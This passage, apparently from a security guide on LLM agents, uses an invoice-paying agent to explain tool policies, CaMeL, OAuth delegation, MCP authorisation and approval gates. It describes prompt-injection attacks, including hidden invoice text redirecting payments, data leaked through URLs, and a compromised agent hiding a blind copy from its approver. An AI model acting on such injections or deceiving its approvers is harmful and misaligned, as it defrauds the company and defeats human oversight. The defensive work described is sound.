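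A limit works best if the software applies it each time the agent calls a tool. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, warns against checking permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. Suppose the invoice agent starts at 9:00, and at 9:05 the clerk freezes a supplier who has reported a break-in. If the software had checked permissions only at start-up, a payment to that supplier would still go through at 9:10, whereas a check on the call itself would refuse it.

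Some rules depend on more than the current tool call. In *AgentGuard*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe an attribute-based access control system, in which rules can refer to any recorded attribute of a request, including the agent's identity, the tool, the arguments, the target address and the session history. A small client inside the agent sends each tool call to a central server, which applies the rules and then allows the call, denies it or sends it to a person. The paper does not measure how many attacks this design stops. For the invoice agent, session history is the most useful attribute because it lets a rule connect an order look-up with a later email.

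### A payment policy for the invoice agent

With these ingredients the company could write a short policy, which software outside the model would apply to every call:

```
Refuse every call that no rule below allows.

read_inbox, look_up_order:  allow

create_payment:  allow if
    the reference is the number of one order,
    the order is delivered and unpaid,
    the account is the one on file for that order,
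    the amount equals the order price and is at most €10,000

send_reply:  allow if
    the recipient is the accounts clerk, or
    the recipient is a supplier's address on file and this run
    has looked up no other supplier's orders
```

The software has to read the order's status from the company's database, never from the agent's account of it. With the model fully under a fraudster's control, the policy gives these results:

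| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay €4,180 to the account ending 2206 for order 7731 | Allowed | Everything matches the order |
| Pay €4,180 to an account ending 9914 for order 7731 | Refused | The account is not on file |
| Pay €41,800 to 2206 for order 7731 | Refused | The order price is €4,180 |
| Pay for order 7731 a second time | Refused | The order is no longer unpaid |
| Pay one cent, with a competitor's prices as the reference | Refused | The reference is not an order number |
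| Email prices to an outside address | Refused | The address is not on file |
| Email a competitor's prices to the timber merchant after looking them up | Refused | The run has looked up another supplier's order |

Only the last refusal depends on what happened earlier in the run. A policy applied to each call separately would allow both the look-up and the email.

### Policies written for one task

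A fixed policy has to permit everything the agent might need, which is more than any one task needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead generates a policy for each task. Before any outside text arrives, a language model uses the user's request and the list of tools to write rules that allow certain tools with certain arguments. Ordinary software then checks each call against the rules and refuses any that no rule allows.

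As the agent learns more, the language model may propose new rules. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the current policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P permits, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Permissions can therefore shrink without anyone's approval but cannot grow without it.

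For the invoice agent, the first generated policy might have to allow payments to any account, because nobody yet knows which supplier has written. Once `look_up_order` returns the record, an update can narrow the permission to €4,180 and the account ending in 2206. But the guarantee depends on how strict the starting policy is. If hidden text in the email causes the policy-writing model to limit payments to the fraudster's account instead, the solver will accept that update because it still narrows the policy. The company would therefore also want its own fixed policy, which Progent supports, and no generated rule can permit a call that the fixed policy forbids.

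On AgentDojo, with an agent built on GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left task completion about the same. Shi and colleagues approved every proposed policy expansion in this test, as a careless user might. The first policy alone cut the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules the model wrote before it saw anything an attacker could alter.

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, also restricts the order of the agent's steps. One query to a language model turns the user's request into a graph. Each node is a step with its permitted tools and any limits on their arguments, and the edges show which steps must come first. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the graph in a few millionths of a second. For the invoice agent, this check would block a payment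 that came before the order look-up. A hijacked agent could still look up the order and then pay the wrong account, unless the graph also fixed the account. In Shavit's tests, 61% of the steps left arguments unconstrained, because a request often does not determine them in advance.

### Sandboxes and network limits

Rules about tool calls do little to limit a tool that runs code, because a single permitted call to run a script can do almost anything. Such a tool needs a sandbox that limits which files, programs and network addresses the code can reach. If the furniture maker let its agent run code to read suppliers' spreadsheet attachments, the sandbox should contain just the one attachment being read and have no network connection. The sandbox can also have security flaws, like the one AgentLens found in Roo-Code.

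Outbound connections need limits even when the agent only seems to be reading. An agent can put stolen prices in the address of a web page it requests, and the page's owner can then read them in the server's logs. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing only addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones the agent has put together itself. For a research assistant that must visit arbitrary pages, it suggests a sandboxed browser that starts without any of the user's logins. Shavit found that when the audit stopped checking web page requests, the share of attacks that got a harmful step past it rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

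### One malicious invoice in CaMeL

The restrictions so far mostly allow or block a call based on its contents. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, also checks where those contents came from. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it as a repair to Willison's 2023 design, which divides the agent between two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads all outside text. This division stops an email from adding steps to the plan, but the email can still corrupt a value that the plan uses, such as an account number. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and who may read it.

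Suppose a fraudster emails an invoice for order 7731 just before the timber merchant's real one arrives. The visible text shows the right amount. In hidden white text, the fraudster lists an account ending in 9914 as the merchant's new one and asks for the company's price list to be sent to an outside address.

1. The privileged model receives the company's instructions and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python:

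```
mail = read_inbox()
inv = quarantined_model("Extract order number, amount, account", mail)
order = look_up_order(inv.order_number)
if order.delivered and inv.amount == order.price:
    create_payment(inv.account, inv.amount, inv.order_number)
else:
    send_reply(clerk, mail)
```

2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, calls `read_inbox` and tags the email as untrusted. The privileged model does not see the email.
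3. The quarantined model reads the invoice, and the white text fools it. It returns order 7731, €4,180 and the account ending in 9914. The request for the price list has no effect, because this model has no tools and the program contains no such step.
4. The interpreter tags all three values as untrusted, because they derive from the email. It allows the order look-up, which only reads.
5. The order is delivered and the amount matches, so the program reaches `create_payment`. Before making the call, the interpreter consults the company's policy. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a suitable rule, which refuses any transfer whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. The interpreter refuses the payment, and the company can have it ask the clerk.

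The same rule would block every honest invoice, because the merchant's real account number also arrives by email. The program has to take the account and the amount from the order record instead. The rule may still block the payment, because in Nikolaou and colleagues' system a value inherits the least trusted tag among the values it depends on, and the email supplied the order number that selected the record. The company would then need an explicit exception for account numbers and prices from its own database. With that exception, the worst a fraudster could do at this step is make the company pay the right supplier the agreed price for goods it has received.

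This protection does not depend on how persuasive the email is. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a version of it for a formal model of such systems: changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. CaMeL's actual interpreter falls somewhat short of this because, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), it can miss a dependency when a program does not take a branch. If a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only when an email contains a certain word, the "no" may keep its trusted tag even though it depends on the email. An attacker can also influence which existing branch the program takes, for example by sending an invoice that goes to the clerk, but cannot add a new branch.

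CaMeL can also fail when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran three agents, each under CaMeL, and asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email a copy to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the tainted summary in its request to the third agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as its user's instructions and added the email to its plan. An instruction hidden in an invoice could spread the same way if the furniture maker used a separate agent for payments.

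The repair sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the repair. The test used the benchmark's fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection, so the result is better evidence about weaker models.

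### What an auditor tests

An auditor can begin by replacing the model with a script that sends the harness every kind of call the policy should refuse, as a fully hostile model would. The script should test the edge of each rule, for example with a payment one cent over the order price or a payment for an order that the company paid a second earlier. The permission check is deterministic, so the auditor does not need to repeat the same call 300 times. A list of examples cannot cover every possible call, but a solver like Progent's can analyze all of them at once. An auditor could use one to check whether the policy permits any payment to an account that is not on file.

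The next test checks whether permitted calls can combine to produce a forbidden result. The invoice policy allows this across two runs. In the first, a hijacked agent looks up a competitor's prices, and the harness saves them in its note on the timber merchant. When the merchant next writes, the harness loads the note. The agent looks up only the merchant's own order, then emails the merchant the competitor's prices. Both runs obey the policy because its look-up rule applies to each run separately. The company could prevent this by keeping other suppliers' data out of each supplier's note.

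CaMeL's own policies check one call at a time, so Nikolaou and colleagues add CaMeLoT, which checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a finite set of states and steps. A program called a model checker then examines every possible path through them for violations of rules about sequences of actions. The furniture maker could require, for example, that no payment follow a change of bank details until the clerk has confirmed the change. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

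Finally, the auditor tests whether the agent can change its own permissions, which the joint guidance says organisations should prohibit. The script should try to edit the policy, connect a new tool and start a second agent with wider access. It should also try indirect routes. If the company later added a tool for updating supplier records, a hijacked agent could change the merchant's account on file to the one ending in 9914 and then make a payment that satisfied every rule. Because the supplier list is in effect part of the policy, the agent should not be able to write to it.

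### The cost in completed work

Some designers openly accept that an agent with fewer powers can do less. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers whose designs prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks" in exchange for security.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL, reported that the protected agent solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one. Peters-Gill and colleagues later measured a larger drop on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates to four others. Applying CaMeL to each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The benchmarks differ too much to compare directly, but the smaller drop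 for stronger models suggests that the loss may shrink as models get better at planning.

Most of the failures happened because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an invoice covering two orders can look up the second one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for that case. In other failures, one agent could not find the requested data and returned something similar, and the program continued without detecting the substitution.

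Shavit's tests show how the drawbacks grow as restrictions are added. The tests replayed logged AgentDojo runs, with and without attacks, and recorded which calls the audit would have stopped. The audit blocks a call if it is outside the plan or out of order, and queries it if only the arguments look wrong.

| Restriction | Attacks that get a harmful step through | Harmless tasks with a refused call | Harmless tasks with a refused or queried call |
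|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Allow list | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Allow list and argument limits | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| Full audit, which adds the order of steps | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| Allow list and argument limits, but no checks on look-ups of the user's own data | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25.4% |

The allow list provides most of the protection. Fixing the order of steps improves protection by about two points but nearly doubles the share of harmless tasks with a refused call. Exempting look-ups recovers some of the lost usefulness without letting more attacks through, because the harm in these attacks almost always came from a later step that wrote or sent something. The runs came from a 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is easier to attack than current models. Because the runs were replayed, the agent could not look for a way around a refusal, so the restrictions look both safer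 and more disruptive to harmless tasks than they would be in use. In AgentDojo's own live tests of a similar allow list, the attack success rate was 6.5% and the agent completed as many tasks as it did without the list.

How much usefulness an agent loses when its tools are limited depends largely on how much of its job the company can specify in advance. Paying an invoice is a fixed procedure with a few exceptions, so the furniture maker's agent should lose little. A research assistant that decides what to read next based on what it has just read would lose much more.

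### Incomplete rules and permitted harm

CaMeL requires users to specify security policies and keep them up to date, which its creators list as a limitation. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he has "enough trouble thinking through those myself". Progent's guarantees also depend on correct and complete policies, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing them by hand as error-prone. Having a model write the policies only partly solves the problem. In Shavit's tests, at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the model had left out of the plan.

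Even the short invoice policy would refuse a correct payment for a part-delivered order. Replaying old invoices would reveal many such cases before release. Until the company fixes them, each refusal takes up some of the clerk's time, which makes it tempting to loosen the rules. That can lead to the kind of attack described in the joint guidance, where an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

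A perfect policy would still permit some harm. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the least privilege a task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one valid product over another. Suppose the timber merchant has agreed to take €600 off order 7731 for warped boards, but the order record still shows €4,180. An invoice for the full price would pass every check. The agent could also pay the wrong one of two delivered orders when the clerk writes "pay the outstanding one", and the checks would allow it. The policy still limits the loss, because the agent cannot pay out more than the total price of the orders that are delivered and unpaid, and all of that money goes to suppliers the company knows and can ask for a refund.

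### Only low-risk tasks

The joint guidance takes restriction furthest. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether simpler automation, or dropping a low-value process, would serve them better. It bases this advice on five categories of risk:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker impersonates it.
- **Design and configuration:** the organisation connects unvetted components, or relies on stale permission checks.
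- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in harmful ways, misreads what people want or deceives them.
- **Structure:** a fault in one agent or tool spreads to others.
- **Accountability:** nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted or who is responsible.

Limits on tools directly address the first two, only contain the damage from the next two, and do little about accountability. The agencies therefore have reason to be cautious even about an agent with a good policy.

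Limiting an agent to trivial tasks can leave it hardly worth having. Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive, do not fit even the Rule of Two. But limits may reduce an agent's usefulness less than it seems, depending on which steps take the most time. If a clerk takes ten minutes to match an invoice to an order and ten seconds to release the matched payment, an agent that only did the matching would still save most of the time, although the clerk might not catch many errors in ten seconds.

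A task's risk also depends on the tool the agent uses for it. A tool that can pay any account is dangerous whoever uses it, while one that can pay only the agreed price to the account on file is not much riskier than a standing order. The guidance leaves some room for this. Under it, organisations should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, widen an agent's access in phases, and require human approval for high-impact actions, which implies that agents will sometimes attempt them. The furniture maker could reasonably start with matching alone, then allow small payments under the policy, and leave new suppliers and large sums to the clerk.

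## The case for managing the agent as an identity with its own credentials

The payment policy limits what the invoice agent can do but does not show who did what. If the agent, the accounts clerk and an old reporting script all use one bank credential, the bank's records will not show which of them made a payment. The company also cannot cut off one without cutting off the other two. Specialists in identity and access management, the work of controlling who can use which systems, consider this an old problem with known remedies. Companies already give each employee an account, limit what it can reach, log its use and close it when the employee leaves, and they do much the same for software. On this view, an agent needs the same treatment, with narrower permissions and credentials that expire sooner.

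In practice, people commonly share their own passwords with agents, and long-lived keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, according to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*. Existing identity systems also assume long-lived human accounts, whereas an agent may exist briefly, update itself and act for many users at once (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026).

### Tokens, scopes and expiry

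Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. When the clerk logs in to the bank, her password authenticates her, and the bank's rule authorises her to pay up to €10,000.

Programs usually prove their authorisation with an access token, a string of data that they send with each request. Access tokens are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes. The issuer typically signs the access token so that the receiving service can detect a forgery. The token includes its audience (the service it is meant for), an expiry time, and scopes, which are named permissions such as `payments:create`.

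Most access tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. A standard called DPoP gives stronger protection by having the program sign each request with a private key that it never sends, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

OAuth is the standard way to issue such tokens. It lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The person approves the program's request at an authorisation server, which issues the token. The service that holds the account checks the token whenever the program uses it.

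### Three ways to give the agent access

The furniture maker could let the agent log in as Ana, the clerk. This takes minutes to set up, but the agent can then do everything Ana can, and the payment records won't show which actions were hers and which were the agent's.

Using a service account, an account for software, avoids impersonating Ana but causes trouble if several programs share it. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose developers, short of time, reuse an existing service account with broad permissions. Within two weeks, the agent has placed orders that breach company policy and changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix" that the finance system approved automatically. Investigators have to reconstruct what happened from only chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs.

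In the third arrangement, the agent has its own identity, and Ana delegates part of her authority to it.

| | Ana's login | Shared service account | Own identity, delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the payment record | Ana | The shared account | Ana and the invoice agent |
| What the agent can do | Everything Ana can | Everything any program on the account needs | Only what Ana and the agent are both allowed to do |
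| How to cut the agent off | Change Ana's password | Replace the credential in every program that uses it | Revoke the agent's access |
| Life of the credential | Until Ana changes it | Often years | Minutes |

### One payment through a delegated-token flow

OAuth's token exchange extension lets a program trade one token for another that has narrower permissions or is meant for a different service. The timber merchant's payment could use it as follows.

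1. Ana signs in through the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff logins, and authorises the agent to pay invoices for her. The harness receives a token that identifies Ana.
2. The harness obtains a second token that identifies the agent. To avoid storing a password, the company can use SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs short-lived cryptographic identities.
3. The model outputs a call to `create_payment`. The harness sends both tokens to the authorisation server, names the payment server as the audience and requests the scope `payments:create`.
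4. The authorisation server checks both tokens and the company's rules on what this agent may do for Ana. It then issues a new token:

```
subject:   ana
actor:     invoice-agent
audience:  payments.furniture.example
scope:     payments:create
expires:   09:10
```

5. The harness sends the tool call with this token. The payment server checks the signature, issuer, audience, scope and expiry, and then applies the payment policy.
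6. The payment server uses its own credential to instruct the bank, and records Ana, the agent and order 7731 beside the payment.

The harness keeps all the tokens out of the model's context. Otherwise, a hijacked model could copy one into an email.

The agent will have to handle some invoices while Ana is away. The harness can hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it uses to get new access tokens in her absence, but a thief would gain more by stealing it than by stealing an access token. Alternatively, the agent can act on its own authority. Its tokens would then not identify a person, so the company would need to record who is responsible for the agent, whom Bradshaw calls its "named sponsor".

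### Less authority at each step

Suppose the company adds a second agent that only matches invoices to orders, and the invoice agent delegates that work to it. Let *U* be the permissions Ana has, *A*₁ and *A*₂ the most that the company allows each agent, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ the permissions each receives for this task. Authority shrinks properly if

*S*₁ ⊆ *U* ∩ *A*₁ and *S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁ ∩ *A*₂

and if no token outlives the one it came from. Ana may read orders, make payments and edit supplier records. The invoice agent may only read orders and make payments, so it cannot change the bank account on file even though Ana can. The matching agent may only read orders. If an invoice hijacks the matching agent, it cannot get a payment token for itself or for any further agent it starts. It could still mislead the invoice agent by returning false results.

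Token exchange can record this chain by nesting one actor inside another, but the authorisation server chooses the scopes, so the standard doesn't guarantee that authority shrinks along the chain. NIST's August post mentions another specification, Transaction Tokens, which is intended to carry the limits of a grant through a chain of people, agents and services.

### The MCP authorisation rules

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, makes authorisation optional. Remote servers that support authorisation should follow the specification. Servers that run on the same machine as the agent should instead take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. An auditor who knows only that a tool "uses MCP" therefore cannot tell whether the tool checks who is calling it.

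If a remote server supports authorisation, it refuses the harness's first request, which carries no token, and points the harness to the right authorisation server. In its token request, the client must name the MCP server it wants to reach, and that server must reject any token that was not issued for it. If the payment server accepted tokens issued for the order server, an attacker who had tampered with the order server could make payments using the tokens it receives with each look-up.

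If a token lacks a scope that a call requires, the server should refuse the call and name the missing scope. The client can then request that scope, which the specification calls step-up authorisation. The new request also includes the old scopes, so that the agent keeps permissions it still needs. Scopes therefore tend to accumulate over a long session, which works against least privilege.

The July revision also tightened the rules for clients that use several authorisation servers. An attacker who controls one server could try to make the client send that server a code or token issued by an honest one. The client must now check which authorisation server a response came from whenever the response includes that information (Dissanayaka, 2026, *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*). Clients also must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

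### Why a server must not pass a token on

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server that calls another service to use a separate token and never forward the one it received from the client. Suppose the payment server forwarded the agent's token to the bank. For this to work, the bank would have to accept tokens issued for the payment server. Anyone who found such a token in the payment server's logs could then use it directly at the bank and bypass the check that the account is on file. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) lists this kind of bypass and damage to the audit trail among its reasons for the ban.

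The ban leaves the payment server with its own powerful bank credential. If the server uses that credential without checking what the caller is allowed to do, it becomes a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler. *Why MCP security is different* points out that MCP does not inherently give a server the identity of the user who started a request. An access token that identifies the user can supply this information, but only if the server requires one.

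### Approved, changed and counterfeit tools

Normally, each employee approves each MCP server separately. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that moves this decision to the company's identity provider. The identity provider issues a signed statement about the user, called an ID-JAG, which the client exchanges for an access token at the MCP server's authorisation server. According to InfoQ (2026), employees then log in once and get access to the servers their organisation has approved.

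Central approval requires a registry that lists each approved agent, server and tool with its owner, version and permitted scopes. But approval can go out of date, because the operator of a remote server can rewrite a tool's description at any time. A local server changes only when someone installs an update, though *Why MCP security is different* observes that few people inspect what an update changed. A second server can also offer a counterfeit tool called `create_payments`, and the model may call it by mistake and send it the details of every invoice.

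The furniture maker can store a fingerprint of each approved tool's name, description and arguments, and have the harness refuse any tool that no longer matches. This would catch a rewritten description or an unfamiliar name, but not new code behind an unchanged description. The company therefore also needs to control updates to the servers it runs and limit what it sends to outside servers.

### What Agent Audit finds

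Software can find some of these problems before an agent goes into service. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, present an open-source scanner, released in March, that reads an agent's Python code and configuration files. It looks for four kinds of problem:

- outside text that can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command, or that the code inserts into the agent's standing instructions
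- passwords, keys and tokens left in files
- MCP settings that give a server too much file access, omit authentication or connect to an unverified source
- programs that run with excessive system privileges

A separate command connects to a running MCP server and reads its tool descriptions without running the tools. It searches the descriptions for planted instructions and compares tool names across servers to find near-copies. The scanner can also report changes since an approved baseline.

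Zhang and colleagues tested the scanner on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised 6 false alarms, all on safe MCP settings. Semgrep, a general-purpose code scanner, found 10 of the 42 with no false alarms, but detected only one of the 12 exposed credentials. Bandit, another general scanner, found 11 of the 37 flaws it was scored on. The comparison shows that general scanners miss problems specific to agents, but the 95% detection rate may not hold for other software, because the scanner's developers also built the benchmark.

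One of the two missed flaws was a credential in a Markdown file, a common format for notes and documentation. NIST's August post lists such files among the places where people leave keys. The scanner also does not track data between functions, so it could miss the connection if one function in the invoice agent read an attachment and another ran its contents. Its code analysis looks for operations such as running commands or querying databases, so it would probably not flag a `create_payment` tool that accepts any account number.

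### Where the NIST work and the internet standards stand

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agent identity, separate from NIST's January request for information on agent security. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a laboratory demonstration of how existing standards can identify agents, delegate authority to them and link their actions to people. The project would produce a practice guide based on commercially available technology.

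Much of the paper is open questions. One is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need to take. Another is how to decide whether a user may see an answer an agent has assembled from several sources. The first project would cover agents inside a company but not agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not help the furniture maker deal with a supplier's agent.

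The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a November talk, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The notice still described the demonstration project as "planned". NIST followed its August post with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. The agency has finished one related document, its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026), which it finalised in September. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. They apply to access tokens generally and do not settle the questions about agents.

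The internet standards are at different stages:

| Standard | Use for an agent | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 | Basis of the MCP authorisation rules | Draft |
| Token exchange | Trades a token for a narrower one | Published |
| DPoP | Ties a token to the program that holds a private key | Published |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Limits a grant to details such as an amount and account | Published |
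| ID-JAG | Lets a company's identity provider manage access to other services | Draft |
| Transaction Tokens | Carries the limits of a grant through a chain of services | In development |

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) is the March version of the ID-JAG draft. A company can therefore build the invoice agent's payment flow from published parts today, but products from different vendors may not yet describe an agent or a chain of agents in the same way.

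### Testing the credentials

An auditor should first check that the company's inventory of agents is complete. The auditor can collect every credential that the bank, the mail server and the order database have accepted in the past 90 days, and match each to a registered agent and a responsible person. Starting from the company's own list would miss the agents that nobody registered.

The auditor can use the same logs to find unused scopes. If the invoice agent has permission to edit orders but has never used it, the company should remove the permission or explain the rare case that requires it. The auditor checks for stale credentials by trying the keys of retired agents and former employees. The auditor should also present the payment server with an expired token, then with a valid token meant for the order server. The payment server should refuse both.

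Next, the auditor revokes the agent's access and measures the time until the payment server first refuses a call. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry, so they continue to accept a revoked token until it expires. If the agent makes one payment a minute and received a one-hour token just before the company revoked its access, it could make nearly 60 more payments, or about five with a five-minute token. The payment server could instead check each token with the authorisation server, which adds a request to every call but can stop payments almost immediately. The company must also revoke the refresh token, or the harness will obtain a new access token.

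To test whether one user can reach another's data, the auditor needs two accounts with different rights. For example, Ana may see purchase prices, but a sales assistant may not. The auditor has Ana ask the agent for a price and then has the sales assistant ask the same question. An agent that uses its own broad database access for everyone will answer both. An agent that checks the sales assistant's rights at the database may also answer both if it has saved Ana's answer in its notes.

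The last test checks attribution by drawing payments at random from the bank's ledger and tracing each one to a tool call, an agent and a person. If 59 randomly chosen payments all trace correctly, the calculation used for clean red-team trials gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of payments would fail the test. The calculation is more reliable here than in red-team trials because past payments don't change in response to the audit.

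### A hijacked agent has valid credentials

Suppose the payment server checks tokens but does not require the account to be on file. White-on-white text in the fraudster's invoice leads the model to pay €4,180 to the account ending in 9914. The harness exchanges the tokens as usual, and the payment server finds the signature, issuer, audience, scope and expiry correct. The payment goes through, and the record accurately names Ana and the invoice agent. Dissanayaka, who defends the MCP rules, concedes that a valid OAuth grant "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it".

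Stronger authentication would not help against hijacking. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes binding an agent's identity to claims such as the signature of its current code and model, and checking them at every critical operation. That would expose an altered program, but the hijacked agent still has the same code and model, and only the text in its context has changed.

A narrower token could help. With Rich Authorization Requests, the company could issue a token valid for one payment of €4,180 to the account ending in 2206. Whether this stops the fraud depends on where the authorisation server gets the account number. If the harness copies it from the model's output, the fraudster's account goes into the token and the payment passes every check. If the authorisation server takes it from the order record, the fraud fails, but the payment policy already provides that protection by requiring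 the account to be on file.

Delegation also makes the record easy to misread. Ana consents once through OAuth, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls she did not anticipate. Her name beside the payment shows whose authority the agent used, but the company should not treat it as evidence that she approved the transfer to 9914.

Separate identities are more useful against other failures, such as a key left in a file, a retired agent whose account still works, or an attempt to reach the bank from a compromised order server. NIST's August post is based on long experience of such failures and does not measure how much the remedies reduce harm from agents. In a hijacking, separate identities mainly limit which systems the agent can reach and help the company respond. Once somebody notices that a payment was wrong, the company can revoke the invoice agent's access while Ana goes on working,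 and can find every other payment the agent made that morning.

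## The case for stopping harmful actions as they happen

An agent can make a wrong payment even when its token is valid and the call obeys every rule. For example, the timber merchant might agree by email to take €600 off order 7731 and then invoice the full price. No tester tried this case, and no rule covers it. Advocates of runtime control conclude that a person or a program must judge consequential actions when the agent proposes them, using what the company knows at that moment.

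The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, accepts that organisations cannot anticipate every risk before release. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) attributes this to models composing the arguments of each tool call as they run, which means that no earlier analysis of the code can determine what an agent will do. Microsoft gives the example of a Slack credential that is harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

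Some requirements don't suit enforcement at run time. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) proposes a test for whether a rule belongs there, based partly on whether software can observe the relevant facts and reach a verdict soon enough. The furniture maker could not tell from any single payment whether its agent pays small suppliers later than large ones, so that question belongs in a later audit.

### Which actions wait for a person

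An approval gate holds a tool call until a person allows it. IMDA recommends gates for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. Its framework describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT tickets by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos's agent handles 60% of tickets on its own, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and waits for an engineer. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

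The furniture maker could sort its agent's actions the same way:

| Tier | Actions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read mail, look up orders, email the clerk, pay a matched invoice of up to €500 to a supplier it has paid before | The agent; Ana reviews a sample afterwards |
| 2 | Pay any other matched invoice of up to €10,000 to an established supplier, or email a supplier about a dispute | Ana approves each action first |
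| 3 | Pay more than €10,000, make the first payment to a new supplier, or change bank details | A person does the work without the agent |

Payments are hard to reverse, so a stricter company would put them all in the second tier or above. Small payments can go in the first tier because an established supplier can credit a mistake against its next invoice. If the company's 20,000 invoices a year were split in the same proportions as Dayos's tickets, Ana would have 6,000 approvals a year, or about 24 each working day.

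Any threshold gives an attacker a reason to split one large action into several small ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) counters this by limiting the number and total value of actions within a time window. The furniture maker could require Ana's approval once the day's automatic payments reach €5,000.

Ana could also approve a plan instead of each step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that several tool calls may carry out one decision, so the agent needs new approval only when it would exceed the authority that decision gave it. If Ana approved a list of twelve payments, the harness would request her approval again for a thirteenth payment or a changed amount. This interrupts her less, but the list must state every payee and amount. If she approved "pay this morning's invoices", she would be authorising payments that nobody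 had yet examined.

### Showing the real call

Many systems show the approver the agent's own description of what it wants to do. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks for a report to be emailed to their boss. A compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and leaves it out of an otherwise accurate description of the email. All 15 language models that acted as approvers allowed the email when they saw only the description.

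The remedy is for a separate program, which the agent cannot reach, to build the approval request from the call itself. For the timber merchant's invoice, Ana might see this on her phone:

```
PAY €4,180.00 to account ending 2206
Supplier:   timber merchant (account on file)
Order:      7731, oak boards, delivered, unpaid
Messages:   2 from this supplier about order 7731  [open]
Expires:    09:30

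Written by the agent, may be false:
"Routine payment. All details match the order."
```

The agent's summary omits the €600 discount, but the link to the messages gives Ana a chance to find it. The program also has to guard against deceptive arguments. An agent can push a harmful command off the screen with thousands of blank characters, or name an argument "Verified by client" so that it looks like a trusted label. Kodathala and colleagues' program therefore makes hidden characters visible and keeps names chosen by the agent in a separate part of the request.

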